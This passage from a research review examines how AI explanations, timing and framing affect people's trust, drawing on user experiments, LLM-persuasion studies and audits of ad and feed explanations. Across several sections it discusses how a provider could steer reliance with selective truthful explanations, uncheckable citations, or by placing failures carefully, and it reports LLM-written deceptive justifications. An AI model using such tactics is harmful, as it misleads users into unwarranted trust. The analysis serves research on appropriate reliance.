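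A much larger study suggests what a useful explanation might have done. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023), 1,326 people chose repeatedly between two models that would invest their money. One model earned the same return for men and women, such as 50%. The other earned more on average but favoured one gender, for instance by returning 40% to men and 80% to women. People chose the fair model more often when they read the returns in a sentence than when they saw them in a bar chart. Gaba and colleagues had expected this, because charts draw attention to large values, while written numbers make differences easier to work out.

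In a later experiment, Gaba and colleagues labelled one of the models as biased. People then chose it less often, even when it was the fairer of the two. The label had a bigger effect than a display of the model's past biased results. If this applies to the bar exam model, one plain sentence about race and gender might have outweighed a lot of padding. But a provider could also exploit such labels, because people believed them without checking them against the figures.

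### Showing strengths first

In the timing experiments, researchers changed the order in which people saw a system's successes and failures. For *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues gave 110 students a program that searched cooking videos for particular actions and ingredients. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff followed rules, such as not using pineapple on more than three days a week. The program was good at recognizing some things, including carrots, and bad at others, including pineapple.

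About half the students began with four rules that showed the program's strengths, and the rest began with four that showed its weaknesses. Everyone eventually checked the same rules, but students who saw the strengths first got more answers wrong, by about half a standard deviation. Nourani and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, since a good first impression seems to have made the students rely too much on the program.

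A bad first impression also misled students. Those who saw the program's weaknesses first underestimated how well it recognized the things it was good at, and were less sure of their estimates. So a provider that revealed its system's worst failures at the start might prevent some mistakes but leave people with too low an opinion of the system.

Some students in each group also saw explanations, which marked the relevant parts of a video and gave the program's confidence in each item it had detected. The explanations did not reduce errors or weaken the effect of order. They made students more confident that they could predict the program's output, but students with and without explanations predicted it equally badly, getting about 60% right when guessing would give 50%. Among students who had explanations, those who saw the program's strengths first reported using the explanations more. Perhaps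 a good first impression makes people more receptive to later explanations.

The researchers included nothing false and left nothing out, so a company could copy this experiment in a product demonstration without permanently hiding anything from customers. But the researchers varied the order of the cases, not the timing of the explanations.

### Ending on a success

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) also studied the order of outputs, without showing participants any explanations. In the study, 364 people viewed 14 images that an AI had classified, either as military security risks or as social media content harmful to children. In most groups, the AI made one mistake, a mild or severe false alarm that came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

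Average trust was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. It was lowest, at 2.72, when the last image had a severe mistake. Freel and colleagues suggest that recent events affect people's judgments more, and that an early mistake leaves the AI time to recover. They warn that companies could exploit this by arranging outputs so that a session ends "on a high note".

The evidence that a provider could hide a severe mistake by moving it from the end of a session to the beginning is weaker than the warning suggests. Freel and colleagues list every significant difference between pairs of conditions, and the difference between early and late severe mistakes is not among them in either the military or the social media setting. The significant differences are between a late, severe mistake in the military setting and either mild mistakes or none. Each condition had only about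 23 people, and the researchers corrected strictly for the many comparisons, so they could easily have missed a real effect. When they left out the groups that saw no mistakes, timing still had a significant effect overall, but only just (p = 0.047).

The two experiments measured the effects of failures differently, and their results seem to favour opposite strategies. In the kitchen experiment, Nourani and colleagues counted errors across a whole task and found that early failures made people more careful, which suggests that a provider seeking compliance should delay failures. Freel and colleagues found that late failures harmed trust more, but they asked for ratings immediately after the last image, when a late mistake was fresh in people's minds. A provider might therefore want to put failures in the middle, where they would affect neither the first impression nor the final rating. Neither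 experiment tested this directly.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Timing can also make people more careful. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick, habitual judgments and makes a person think at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people. The first made people decide before they saw the AI's advice and then let them change their minds. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

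Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained each with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in taste. A quarter of the time, the AI failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Its explanation could then be accurate about the suggested swap but omit the main source. An attentive participant could notice the omission because the display listed the ingredients the AI had recognized.

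When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice and explanation chose to replace the same wrong ingredient as the AI 64% of the time. Cognitive forcing reduced this to 48%. It also raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but 49% of people without any AI picked it. On the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

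These results combine the three designs. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show how much effect deciding first has by itself. People in the student dropout experiment also made a first choice alone, and that was not enough to prevent over-reliance.

Cognitive forcing did not improve accuracy overall. People identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. They did much better with it when the AI was wrong, so the averages imply that their accuracy fell slightly when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%.

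Users rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and preference, although those differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user ratings would therefore probably show the advice and explanation at once, and unintentionally increase over-reliance.

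Buçinca and colleagues report that the benefits went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% among people who scored above the median for this trait, and from 50% to 37% among the rest. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, but the second was not much smaller, and finding one significant and one non-significant result does not show that the two reductions differ. When the AI was wrong, the lower-scoring half also improved at spotting the right ingredient, from 9% to 26%. The higher-scoring half were the ones who trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

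### How well the evidence supports each technique

To show that a true explanation can create unwarranted trust, an experiment needs to vary the explanation while keeping it true. It should also measure what people do, not only what they say. The table compares the main experiments on these points.

| | What varied | Strictly true? | Measured reliance? | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | Facts named in the explanation | No | No | About 10 |
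| Li and Yin | Importance scores in the explanation | No | Yes | 46 to 92 |
| Correll and colleagues | Amount of irrelevant information | Yes | Yes | 27 or 28 |
| Nourani and colleagues | Order of strengths and weaknesses | Yes | Yes, indirectly | About 55 |
| Freel and colleagues | Severity and position of a mistake | Yes | No | About 23 |

Padding has the most direct evidence, because the experiment by Correll and colleagues meets all three requirements. But it is a single small experiment that used an extreme model and included no useful explanation for comparison. A replication with a few hundred people and that extra condition would be cheap and could strengthen or weaken the conclusion.

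Selection produced the largest effect, in the bail experiment, but the explanation there misstated what the model used. The effect would probably persist with a strictly truthful explanation, because the students' approval depended on whether they saw race and gender, and a provider can often leave these out without saying anything false. The lender did so by choosing a counterfactual about income and a permanent contract. This is an inference from two kinds of evidence, and none of these experiments showed it directly.

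There is reasonable evidence that order matters, but it mostly concerns the AI's outputs rather than its explanations. Buçinca and colleagues come closest to testing when an explanation should appear. In their experiment, over-reliance was 16 percentage points higher when advice and explanation appeared immediately than in designs that made people think first. This effect is about as large as that of padding and comes from a bigger experiment. But the advice and the explanation arrived together, so the delay may have worked by holding back the advice.

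Li and Yin's method could provide the missing test of selection with few changes. Researchers would generate several valid counterfactuals for each rejected loan applicant, instead of inventing importance scores, and use the network to pick the most persuasive one. They would then compare it, on new participants, with the counterfactual ranked first by a criterion chosen in advance.

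## Experiments with explanations written by language models

A language model can write a justification for any answer, including a wrong one. It can then change the justification's tone, evidence or format without changing the answer. In the hiring example, the employer could ask for a sympathetic letter about the gap in employment, a technical one, or one that cites research on how quickly skills fade. Several experiments have tested which features of these justifications make people trust an answer, and which help them judge whether it is right.

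### Framing a wrong answer

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and format of explanations. The reasoning was one of seven kinds, such as an analogy or a step-by-step derivation. The evidence was citations and statistics, equations, or nothing from outside the model. The tone was flattering, empathetic or neutral, and the format was either plain prose or text with bullet points, bold type and emoji. Llama 3.3, an older language model, wrote explanations for the 126 possible combinations.

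The 205 participants each saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. The AI's answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. One explanation argues that the epiglottis keeps food out of the airway by moving up, when it actually folds down. The explanation includes a note of sympathy for readers who find biology overwhelming, compares the epiglottis to a smart lid, and cites a standard physiology textbook with its ISBN.

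Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave a reason for each rating. In about 65% of cases, they cited the explanation as their reason, and average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When participants said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were much further apart, at 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The difference between 4.53 and 4.59 is small and fairly precisely estimated, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.05 to 0.18. But the two figures are close partly because the cases were grouped by the reasons people gave. Someone who recognizes a wrong answer will often credit their own knowledge, so the remaining cases are mostly ones where people couldn't tell. Across all cases, average trust was about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for right ones, so people did distinguish them a little. Their own knowledge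 didn't reliably protect them either, because wrong answers still scored above the midpoint of the scale when people relied on it to judge them.

The design also doesn't separate framing from correctness, because right answers came with valid explanations and wrong answers with unsound ones. In mathematics, history and law, trust was at least a point lower for wrong answers, but on questions about biology and health, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones (5.10 against 4.76). The errors are unlikely to have made those answers more convincing, so the texts or the questions probably differed in other ways. A cleaner test of framing would compare people's reactions to the same wrong answer presented in several styles.

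Fan and colleagues report that people trusted explanations with citations and statistics more than explanations without outside evidence in nearly every subject, and trusted a neutral tone more than flattery or empathy in most. They conclude that wrong answers are most persuasive when the explanation resembles expert communication.

The ranking of complete combinations is much less reliable. Equations appeared only in mathematics and logic questions, where people were comparatively good at spotting wrong answers. All ten of the lowest-ranked combinations used equations, but so did five of the top ten. There were 42 combinations with equations and only 162 ratings of right answers in those subjects, so each combination's score depends on about four of these ratings at most.

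The ratings measured trust rather than reliance, because nobody had to accept or reject an answer. The survey asked how much people trusted the explanation, but Fan and colleagues interpret the ratings as trust in the answer. They also discarded the explanations that another language model rated least trustworthy, much as a provider trying to persuade people would.

### Arguments for the wrong verdict

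An AI's verdict can mislead people even without a reason, so an experiment on explanations needs to measure what the reason adds. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict, such as "This is false", and could change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason. GPT-3, a much older language model, wrote the reasons by completing "This is false because" or "This is true because". An explanation counted as deceptive if it argued for the wrong verdict.

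Wrong verdicts without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive explanations shifted these beliefs by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the same directions, so the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the total effect in both cases.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues did not preregister this comparison. They suggest that deceptive explanations, like fake news, may be more persuasive because of their novelty and emotional content. A simpler possibility is that people who were already right had more room to move in the wrong direction. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can go up by only 1 point after an honest explanation, but down by 3 after a deceptive one. So the result doesn't establish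 that false arguments are more convincing than true ones of the same quality.

An explanation is logically valid if its verdict follows from the reason it gives. Suppose a headline says that a city has banned cars from its centre. "This is false because the council voted the ban down" is valid, whether or not the vote happened. "This is false because many residents drive to work" is invalid, because a city can ban cars that people use. When a deceptive explanation argued that a false headline was true, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid than if it was valid. For true headlines, validity had no significant effect.

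Danry and colleagues see this as a reason to teach people logic. But the experiment used only 28 headlines, or about seven deceptive explanations for each combination of true or false headline and valid or invalid argument. A few unusually weak arguments could have produced the difference. Training in logic would also do little to help readers reject a valid argument from a false premise, because they would need to know or check the facts.

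Other traits did not clearly protect people from deceptive explanations. Participants who did well on a test of resisting tempting but wrong first answers were no less affected. Those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. This may reflect overconfidence, since nobody tested their actual knowledge.

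GPT-3's deceptive explanations were generally inaccurate, so this experiment is better evidence about false explanations than about true but misleading ones. Newer models could probably write both kinds more persuasively.

### Finding errors in a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace gives readers more to examine than a short justification, but it can be hard to read. Among people interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some checked whether the initial plan was reasonable, some went to the key assumptions or results, and one looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Long traces overloaded the interviewees, and they lost track of the reasoning when the model corrected itself or branched off. To check a step, they searched the web or compared it with what they already knew.

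The format of a reasoning trace affects how easily people find mistakes in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, on problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. They had planted one error in some of the traces, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

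| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct traces | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

Lim and colleagues emphasize that the most popular format was not the most useful one. The plan format did make errors harder to find than plain steps, by a margin that chance does not easily explain, but it was the more popular format by only 13 votes to 11. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because each person judged only one trace in each format. The percentages represent 2 false alarms in 26 correct traces for plain steps and 5 in 26 for the plan format.

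Participants had two advantages over most users of AI. They knew they were looking for errors, and they saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could spot errors by comparing a faulty trace with a correct one. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually sees one trace and has no particular reason to suspect it.

### Deciding whether to accept an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge whether eight answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems were correct. The problems came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants were in a position closer to that of an ordinary user, since they knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. DeepSeek R1, an older reasoning model, had answered four problems correctly and four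 incorrectly. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

The experiment had five groups of about 25 people. One group saw only the answer, one saw the model's full reasoning trace, and one saw a summary of the trace, like those many commercial products show. The fourth group saw an argument for the answer, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model had written these arguments afterwards.

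| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |

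Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust" and say that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased it. But in their own figures, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation.

With a one-sided argument, the over-reliance rate (the column for wrong answers) rises from 54.2% to 58.0%, while false trust falls from 47.3% to 43.9%. False trust can fall because it is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it also depends on how many right answers people accept. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people without an explanation would accept about 60 of the right ones and 54 of the wrong ones. With a one-sided argument, they would accept about 74 and 58. They would accept four more wrong answers, but wrong answers would be a smaller share of all the answers they accept.

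Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure without explanations to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. That is plausible, but it means explanations gave people some information they lacked. They call traces "persuasive but not informative", yet people who saw full traces accepted many more right answers, and no more wrong ones, than the answer-only group.

These results are uncertain because each figure for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgements. The difference between two such figures has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and probably more, since some people are consistently more trusting than others. The 3.8-point rise in wrong answers accepted is far too small to interpret. The increases of about 14 points in right answers accepted are at the edge of what the experiment could detect.

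Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided argument had the highest share of positive responses, at 83%, although a different model had written it after the answer was produced. The full trace had the lowest, at 56.5%. A trace may not show what really produced an answer either, but the answering model does write it while working toward that answer.

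People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct more often in the second case (67%, compared with 56%). Most answers that followed unhelpful traces were wrong. Perhaps a model writes a more tangled trace when a question is hard for it, and readers who can't follow the trace are right to become suspicious. A summary could remove that warning by making every trace look tidy, but the experiment was too small to show whether it did.

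### Arguments on both sides

People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group. They accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same as people who saw no explanation, so the arguments may have changed which answers people accepted without changing their overall trust. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for this reason.

The evidence for this promising idea is weak. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about half the margin of error. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take at least 180 people per group, and the study had 25. Overall accuracy was 60.4% both for people who saw two-sided arguments and for those who saw full traces.

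It isn't clear what the arguments against an answer contributed. In the paper's example, the model responds to a correct answer to a calculus problem by listing possible mistakes, such as a wrong sign or a forgotten factor, without finding one. A warning like this would apply to almost any calculation. If the benefit is real, objections to wrong answers must have been more specific or more convincing than objections to right ones. Researchers could check this by swapping the objections between problems, as Lukassen and colleagues did with their electricity forecasts.

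A provider that wrote both arguments could also exploit the format by pairing a strong case for its answer with a weak case against it, which would make the explanation look balanced. An independent critic would be a better source of objections, especially if it were rewarded for finding real errors. Palod and colleagues did not test a provider that slants the arguments this way or an independent critic.

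### Sources and inconsistencies

Readers can also check an answer against sources, not just the AI's own arguments. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied people answering general-knowledge questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, as a useful explanation should.

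This seems to conflict with the finding that citations raised trust even in wrong answers. The difference may be whether people could look at the source. Fan and colleagues warned participants whenever they left the survey page and excluded anyone who left more than five times. Participants could see that an explanation named a textbook, but had little chance to find out whether the book supported it. Kim and colleagues similarly expect that junk sources or broken links would not help.

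Readers who don't open a reference may take its presence as a sign of quality, even though opening it might show that it doesn't support the answer. A provider that wants trust without scrutiny could therefore cite sources that are hard to check, such as long books, articles behind paywalls or documents that only its staff can read. These sources could all be real and relevant, so the citations would be accurate.

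People also relied less on wrong answers when parts of the explanation contradicted each other. Language models produce such contradictions because their training does not ensure logical consistency. They may also answer the same question differently each time. Users can check for this by asking again, but they will not see it in a product that shows only one polished answer.

A provider can have a second model edit an explanation to remove contradictions. This benefits users if the editing also fixes the wrong answer, but if it only makes the explanation more coherent, they lose evidence of the error.

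### Explaining pictures and explaining arguments

How much a written explanation helps may depend on how well the problem can be described in words. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave students either visual puzzles, which involved finding the missing panel in a pattern, or logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on six of ten problems, and each group had 20 people. A wrong answer from the AI counted as corrected only if the student rejected it and picked the right one.

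| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic: explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

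On the puzzles, people corrected fewer wrong answers when they saw a written explanation than when they saw the probability that the AI gave to each option, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = .055). The explanation group also got its answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older language model that wrote the explanations too, while the probability group got its answers and probabilities from a specialized image model. The two groups therefore saw different wrong answers, and some may have been easier to spot.

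In a separate study, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answer to each puzzle first and the explanation afterwards. The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. The explanations seem to have made the students more confident but no more accurate, although half of the explanations were heatmaps of the image rather than text.

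The logic questions gave the opposite result. People who saw explanations by ChatGPT-5 accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Their accuracy was 72.5%, significantly higher than that of every other group, and they were the only group to exceed the AI's own 60%. They still left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

The evidence that the explanations helped people correct errors is a little weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The paper reports the same value for the test statistic on both measures, so one of the two values is probably a copying mistake.

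Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. A reader can compare an argument with the passage it discusses, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. This fits the view that explanations help when they make checking easier. It doesn't explain why the expert explanations tested by Bansal and colleagues did less well. Those were also verbal arguments about the same kind of question, but they made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. The quality of the text may matter as much as the type of problem, and the two tasks also used different models, so it is unclear which factor was decisive.

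### Which features inform and which only persuade

A feature of an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it differs between them in a way that readers can notice. A neutral tone and the name of a textbook that nobody will open can both raise trust, but they don't help readers judge the answer, because a language model can include them whether the answer is right or wrong.

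Checkable sources and inconsistencies left in the text have the best support as aids to judgement. Plain steps make planted errors easier to find, at least for people looking for them. Two-sided arguments may help, but a larger experiment could easily find that they don't. The explanations that worked so well on the law school questions were both fluent and informative, so fluency is not in itself a warning sign.

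User ratings are a poor guide to how well these features work, as they were for the cognitive forcing designs. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people found the one-sided argument much more helpful than the full trace, but they judged answers no better with it.

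## Audits and interviews: explanations in products and workplaces

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote or selected the explanations themselves. Other researchers have checked whether real products mislead people in similar ways. In an audit, they compare a product's explanation with facts from another source. This can prove that the explanation is incomplete or wrong, but it seldom reveals why the company wrote it that way or whether it made users trust the product more. Interviews and observation can reveal the motives and habits of people who work with AI systems, but not how common these are.

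### Buying ads to learn the real reasons

Facebook lets users ask why they are seeing a particular ad. Outsiders can't normally check the answer, because only Facebook and the advertiser know whom the advertiser chose to reach. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, checked the explanations by buying ads themselves. They recruited 35 volunteers among their co-workers and families, whose browsers recorded each ad and its explanation. They then aimed ads for holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice at these volunteers, usually bidding about three times Facebook's suggested price so that the ads would appear. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, which gave the researchers 254 explanations to compare with their real targeting.

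| What the researchers chose | What Facebook told the user |
|---|---|
| Two or three attributes, such as interests | Only one of them |
| An attribute supplied by a data broker | The broker's name, but not the attribute |
| People without a certain attribute | Nothing about the exclusion |
| No location | That the advertiser might want people who live where the user was |

Data brokers, which sell personal information, supplied 45% of the ready-made attributes that US advertisers could choose from, including financial details such as net worth.

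Facebook seems to have followed a rule in choosing which attribute to name. When the attributes were of the same type, it named the one that more users had, in all 52 explanations from 23 campaigns. For example, it would name video games, an interest of 915 million users, over photography, an interest of 659 million. If Facebook had picked at random, the chance of this in all 23 campaigns would be about 1 in 8 million. When the types differed, it named demographic facts first, then interests, then uploaded contact lists, and then behaviour, such as past purchases. Andreou and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often considered facts about their behaviour more sensitive than demographic ones.

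The more people share an attribute, the less it explains why an advertiser picked any one of them. Suppose a lender aims an ad at people who are interested in both gambling and video games. If more users are interested in video games than in gambling, Facebook would mention only video games. The explanation would be true, and although the lender didn't write it, the lender could have kept gambling out of it by adding video games to the targeting.

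With the false hint about location, Facebook added a reason instead of leaving one out. The researchers set no location in 65 campaigns, yet every explanation suggested that the advertiser might be looking for people in the user's area. The explanations weren't strictly false, because they said "may". Andreou and colleagues call them misleading but don't believe that Facebook misled users intentionally.

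Only 14 volunteers received the researchers' ads, but a single example is enough to prove that Facebook's explanations could be incomplete. The evidence for the rule is weaker in places. For instance, the finding that contact lists took priority over behaviour is based on just four campaigns.

### Explanations when AI chooses the audience

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since changed the tool. An explanation can now list several criteria, and one published example names both food and pizza as interests. In February 2023 Meta added a summary of how a person's activity, on and off its sites, may inform the machine learning models that select ads. *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (Pavón, 2023) announced this summary for Facebook, and Meta extended it to Instagram between October 2023 and April 2025.

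Meta has encouraged advertisers to let its AI find the audience. Advertisers who do so may specify very little, so an explanation that lists their choices contains little information. For *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 Facebook ads and their explanations from 201 people. For 67% of the local ads, such as those for nearby events or houses for sale, the explanation gave only generic criteria such as age, gender, language and living in the United States.

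These explanations may well have been accurate. If an advertiser asked for adults in the United States and Meta's AI worked out who lived near the event, the explanation could list all the advertiser's choices and still omit the reason a particular person saw the ad. Castleman and Korolova suspect this happened but can't confirm it, because they collected other companies' ads and didn't know the true settings. Their categories also seem to cover only the advertiser's criteria, not the newer summary of the user's activity.

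In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2024), Burgess, Carah and colleagues found similar gaps in the explanations for ads on their own Facebook and Instagram accounts. Meta explained an ad for a performing arts centre in Brisbane by saying that the user was at least 18 and in Australia. Meta is unlikely to have shown the ad indiscriminately to adults across the country. The explanation was technically correct, but it left out whatever had narrowed the audience.

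Incomplete explanations also make it harder for people to change what they see. Castleman and Korolova had 74 participants tell Facebook to show them fewer ads about parenting or weight control. This didn't significantly reduce the number of such ads, and most explanations for the ads that still appeared were generic. Facebook's ad setting may still have had some effect. Among people assigned the parenting topic, the share of parenting ads fell from 16.3% to 13.9% for those who used the setting and rose from 13.0% to 19.1% for those who didn't. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

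### Four platforms compared

A later audit covers more platforms, which a European law requires to tell users the main reasons for each ad. In *A Year Under the DSA*, Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026) analysed 48,511 explanations that users in Germany received on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. Most came from Facebook, where they went back as far as 2017. To compare the platforms, the researchers used 3,500 explanations from each, dated September 2024 to March 2025.

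Facebook and Instagram gave fairly detailed and consistent explanations. YouTube's were mostly generic, and X sometimes told users that the reason was "not available". Benzaamia and colleagues also ran their own campaigns on YouTube and found that some criteria they had chosen never appeared in the explanations.

The good result for Facebook may be compatible with the generic explanations that Castleman and Korolova found, because the two audits cover different countries and Benzaamia and colleagues were partly comparing Facebook with platforms that disclosed less. An explanation can also be precise about the criteria it lists but omit how an AI system chose among everyone who met them.

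Platforms must also publish a searchable record of their ads, which could let outsiders check the explanations. But these records were also incomplete. They omitted 46.5% of the targeting attributes that users saw in explanations on Google and 28.9% of those on X. They also attributed every criterion to the advertiser, including some that the researchers' own campaigns showed the platform had added. An auditor who relied on these records could blame an advertiser for a choice the platform had made.

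### An account that never commented

TikTok also tells users why it recommended a video. According to the company's announcement, quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*, the purpose is to help people understand why they see a particular video. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) tested this with automated accounts, so they knew everything each account had done. They compared the explanations with the accounts' behaviour and with data about the videos.

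Many of TikTok's explanations didn't match the accounts' activity. One account had never posted a comment, but TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos recommended to it. Every explanation also included reasons that were too general to be informative because they applied to everyone, such as the video's popularity in the user's country.

The reason about comments was false rather than just selective, and TikTok gave it without the "may" that Facebook used in its hint about location. A person who comments often couldn't notice such a mistake, because the same sentence would sound right. However, the 34% figure comes from one account and isn't the overall rate of false explanations on TikTok. We also can't tell from the audit whether the cause was a programming error, a stock phrase or a decision to make recommendations seem more personal.

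The figure may also be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to reproduce earlier studies of how TikTok personalizes its feed, and found that the situation had changed significantly in three years and that choosing a different measure could completely change the result. Data the researchers later obtained from TikTok suggested that its system may sometimes ignore likes and follows from automated accounts. That could distort an audit of what influences the feed, but it can't explain the false reasons about comments, because an account that never commented had no comments to ignore.

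The methods that worked for ads and videos are harder to use on decisions about loans or jobs. Anyone can buy an ad and know its true targeting, or open an account and control its history. A researcher who sends made-up applications to a bank or employer can compare the replies, but doesn't know how the scoring tool reached its decisions.

### Data scientists who trusted their tools

Inside a company, the data scientists who build and test its models are best placed to notice a misleading explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each had charts from one of two popular explanation tools, either SHAP or one that builds models simple enough to chart one input at a time.

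The researchers had built problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed anything odd, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. On average, participants caught 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

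The chart was faithful in this case. The model had learned to treat 38 as special because of a fault in the data. So the participant had an accurate explanation of a bad model and used it to justify the model instead of questioning it.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the correct charts, and the rest saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready to deploy as the others did. Few in either group mentioned any suspicions. Across both groups, 18.3% rated the model as unready and 14.2% were neutral. More experienced participants were less inclined to support deployment based on the rearranged charts.

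Neither study had a group without explanations, so they can't show that the tools raised trust or made people miss more problems. The survey participants also had nothing to lose if the model failed. The studies do document a habit of taking charts at face value, and some participants planned to use the charts, and the stories they had built around them, to convince customers that the model was ready. A misleading explanation can therefore reach customers through employees who sincerely believe it.

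Technical training doesn't reliably prevent this. In the robot experiment by Ehsan and Riedl, people with a background in AI also read too much into unlabeled numbers.

### Why providers explain as they do

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports interviews with about 30 people from roughly 20 organizations on how they used explanations. Most of the explanations helped engineers debug their models, and few went to the people the models affected.

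Data scientists have ordinary reasons to be selective when they explain a model to others. A study of *Gamut*, an interactive tool for inspecting models, found that professionals adapted explanations to their audience and often had to balance simplicity against completeness. *Trust in Data Science* (2020) reports a less innocent pattern from fieldwork in a company, where business staff found it hard to trust results that nobody could explain. The data scientists often couldn't explain particular decisions, so they described how the algorithm worked in general, which few of the business staff found useful. Several times, the team instead emphasized how valuable the results were and played down the need to understand the model. Even if the results were as good as the team believed, this was an attempt to win trust by directing attention away from what the team couldn't explain.

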